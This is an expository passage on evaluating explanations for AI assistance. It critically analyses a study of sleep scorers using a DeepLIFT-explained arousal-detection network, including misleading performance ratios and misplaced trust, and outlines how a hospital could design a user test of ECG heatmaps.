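The effect of an explanation may also depend on its format and its readers' experience. Kraft and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues of X-ray diagnosis, in which local explanations improved radiologists' accuracy more than comparisons with typical examples did. In a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited the most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. Both findings come from medicine and may not apply to people reading text.

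Changing the interface could do more to stop people following wrong advice than changing the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people often accepted wrong suggestions, but did so less when the interface made them think about the case first. Two-decision studies also make people think first, because participants decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. These studies may therefore underestimate how often people would follow wrong advice in ordinary use.

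### Sleep specialists and DeepLIFT

Few studies test explanations of time-series models on people who do the task for a living. Kraft and colleagues recruited eight professional sleep scorers, who mark arousals in overnight recordings. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the EEG, and their number per hour helps doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

The scorers worked with a convolutional network that suggests where arousals begin. In the opaque version, they saw only the suggestions. The transparent version added DeepLIFT scores, drawn as coloured points on the ten most important channels, and a chart of each channel's overall importance. It also showed the network's confidence at every moment, its threshold and the most likely starting point of each arousal.

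Each scorer worked on four recordings, two of them with AI assistance from the start. For the other two, the scorer marked arousals alone and then checked the result against the network's suggestions. One recording in each pair came with the transparent version. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with the clinic's own labels as the reference.

| Assistance | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio | Median time (minutes) |
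|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later check, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 |
| Later check, opaque | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 |
| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 |
| From the start, opaque | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 |

The paper's abstract reports that transparent assistance, when used as a later check, improved median event-level performance by about 30% over opaque assistance. The 30% comes from comparing the ratios, 0.90 and 0.69. The scorers' actual F1 scores, 0.59 and 0.52, differ by only 13%. When scorers had assistance from the start, the transparent version led to a higher ratio but a lower F1 score than the opaque one.

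Kraft and colleagues divided the scorers' results by the AI's score because each kind of assistance used a different recording, and some recordings were harder for the AI. But this division can create a difference even when the scorers do equally well. If they had ignored the AI and scored 0.55 on both recordings used for later checks, the ratios would have been 0.83 and 0.73, giving the transparent version an apparent advantage of 14%. Kraft and colleagues warn that a high ratio shows only that people stayed close to the AI's suggestions, which may reflect compliance rather than better work.

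It is also unclear which of the added suggestions were right. The clinic's labels came from the same dataset as the network's training labels, and a single expert had labelled each recording. Kraft and colleagues therefore built a second reference by combining the clinic's labels with the marks that the scorers made without assistance. The average F1 score against this consensus was 0.57 both with and without AI.

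After checking their work against the AI's suggestions, the scorers had on average 47 more marks than before across the two recordings combined. About 30 of these were correct and 17 wrong by the clinic's labels, but only about 13 were correct and 34 wrong by the consensus. Whether the scorers' reliance on the AI looks mostly warranted therefore depends on whether the clinic's labels or the consensus is used as the reference.

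Neither standard is reliable. The scorers agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. Under the consensus, a correct suggestion also counts as wrong if the scorers missed the arousal when working alone.

For diagnosis, the total number of arousals matters more than the position of each one. The timing of the assistance affected this total most clearly, while transparency had no statistically significant effect on it. Scorers who had help from the start undercounted by about 24 percentage points more than those who used it as a later check. Six of the eight scorers still preferred help from the start, which was also much faster.

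Scoring took about twice as long with the transparent version as with the opaque one. Some of the extra time may come from the study's rules, which required scorers to engage with the explanations. Kraft and colleagues also saw people speed up with practice. One scorer said the transparent version made the work much faster. This was true when the scorer had assistance from the start, but in the later check the same person took about twice as long with it.

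The scorers trusted the transparent version of the AI more than the opaque one, with average ratings of 8.8 and 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, slightly below their trust in the transparent version. All eight said that they fully understood the explanations.

The explanations may not have deserved this trust. DeepLIFT compared each recording with random noise, and Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that this may have distorted the scores for some channels. Breathing movements and pulse ranked highest in the importance chart, but the medical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG. One scorer noticed that the AI used very different data from a human evaluator. The network may really have relied on these indirect signs, or the attribution may have overstated them, and no scorer could have told which from the display.

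The study cannot show that the attributions caused any of the benefits, because the attributions always appeared with the confidence scores. Scorers rated the two almost equally helpful, at 8.4 for the local attributions and 8.5 for the confidence display. Confidence scores alone might have worked as well in much less time.

One participant relied on the AI far more than the others did. This scorer said that the AI had marked 95% of the arousals correctly. If the scorer meant that it had found nearly all of them, that was close to the truth, since the AI found 96% of the arousals in the consensus. But only 35% of the AI's marks matched the consensus, or 62% by the clinic's labels. In the later checks, the scorer's marks that matched the consensus rose from 56 to 75, while those that didn't rose from 156 to 236. Kraft and colleagues reasonably describe this as misplaced trust.

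The same scorer finished one recording in five minutes, compared with a median of 18, by looking only at the places the AI had marked. This happened with the opaque version, so explanations cannot have directly caused it, although the scorer may have seen them earlier in the study. The scorer's total count for that recording was the closest to the clinic's because the AI had done well on it, so the result does not show that the strategy is safe on other recordings.

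### Designing a user test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heatmaps would help its doctors use a network that detects thickened heart muscle in electrocardiograms. The basic test would compare doctors who see the network's outputs with heatmaps to doctors who see the same outputs without them. A group working without the network would show whether the network helps at all. If the display also includes confidence scores, another group should see the scores without heatmaps, or the test will have the same problem as the sleep study.

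It also helps to give one group false heatmaps, such as real ones shifted in time. If doctors follow the network equally often with real and false heatmaps, they are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content. Baer and colleagues shifted the coloured bands in this way in their forward-simulation study.

The test needs enough errors to measure how doctors respond to them. If the network gets 15 of 60 recordings wrong, a doctor who would get 80% of those 15 right alone has 12 opportunities to be misled by the network. Participants in the tweet study had one such opportunity with the best classifier. Old recordings are suitable because no patient's treatment depends on the answers. The errors should be ones the network really made, so that the test includes the heatmaps it produces when it is wrong. Doctors may be more cautious with a network that is wrong 25% of the time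 than with one that is wrong 5% of the time, so a second version with fewer errors and more participants would be a useful check.

The correct answers should come from a source independent of both the participants and the network's training labels. For thickened heart muscle, that source can be an ultrasound scan. Where no such test exists, as with sleep arousals, several outside experts could label the recordings, and researchers should report how much the conclusions change with the choice of expert.

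If each doctor works under several conditions, the recordings have to rotate between conditions. With eight doctors, four sets of recordings and four conditions, each set can appear in each condition for two doctors. A difficult set then affects all conditions equally, so there is no need to divide by the network's own score. The order of the conditions should also vary, because people learn and get tired during the test.

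Study participants should be people who would use the system. Students can judge whether a tweet is offensive, but most cannot read an electrocardiogram. Kraft and colleagues report that only about 5% of evaluations of explanations test real users on real tasks. Recruitment is one obstacle. Many sleep experts, for example, refused to take part because they feared that AI would replace them. Collecting many decisions from each person does not fully make up for a small group, because 60 decisions by one doctor are not equivalent to one decision by each of 60 doctors. The analysis has to treat the doctor as the unit, or one unusually trusting participant could determine the result.

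For every recording, the software should store the doctor's first decision, the final decision and the time taken. The hospital can calculate both reliance rates from these records. If doctors also answer a short question about trust after each case, the hospital can check whether those who say a heatmap was convincing also followed the network when it was wrong. It can measure how much having to decide first affects the results by adding a separate group of doctors who see the output immediately, as in normal use.

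The hospital should decide in advance what result would justify using the heatmaps. It might require that doctors accept at least a fifth fewer wrong outputs, accept correct ones as often as before and spend at most 30 extra seconds per recording. A higher trust rating would not count towards the decision.
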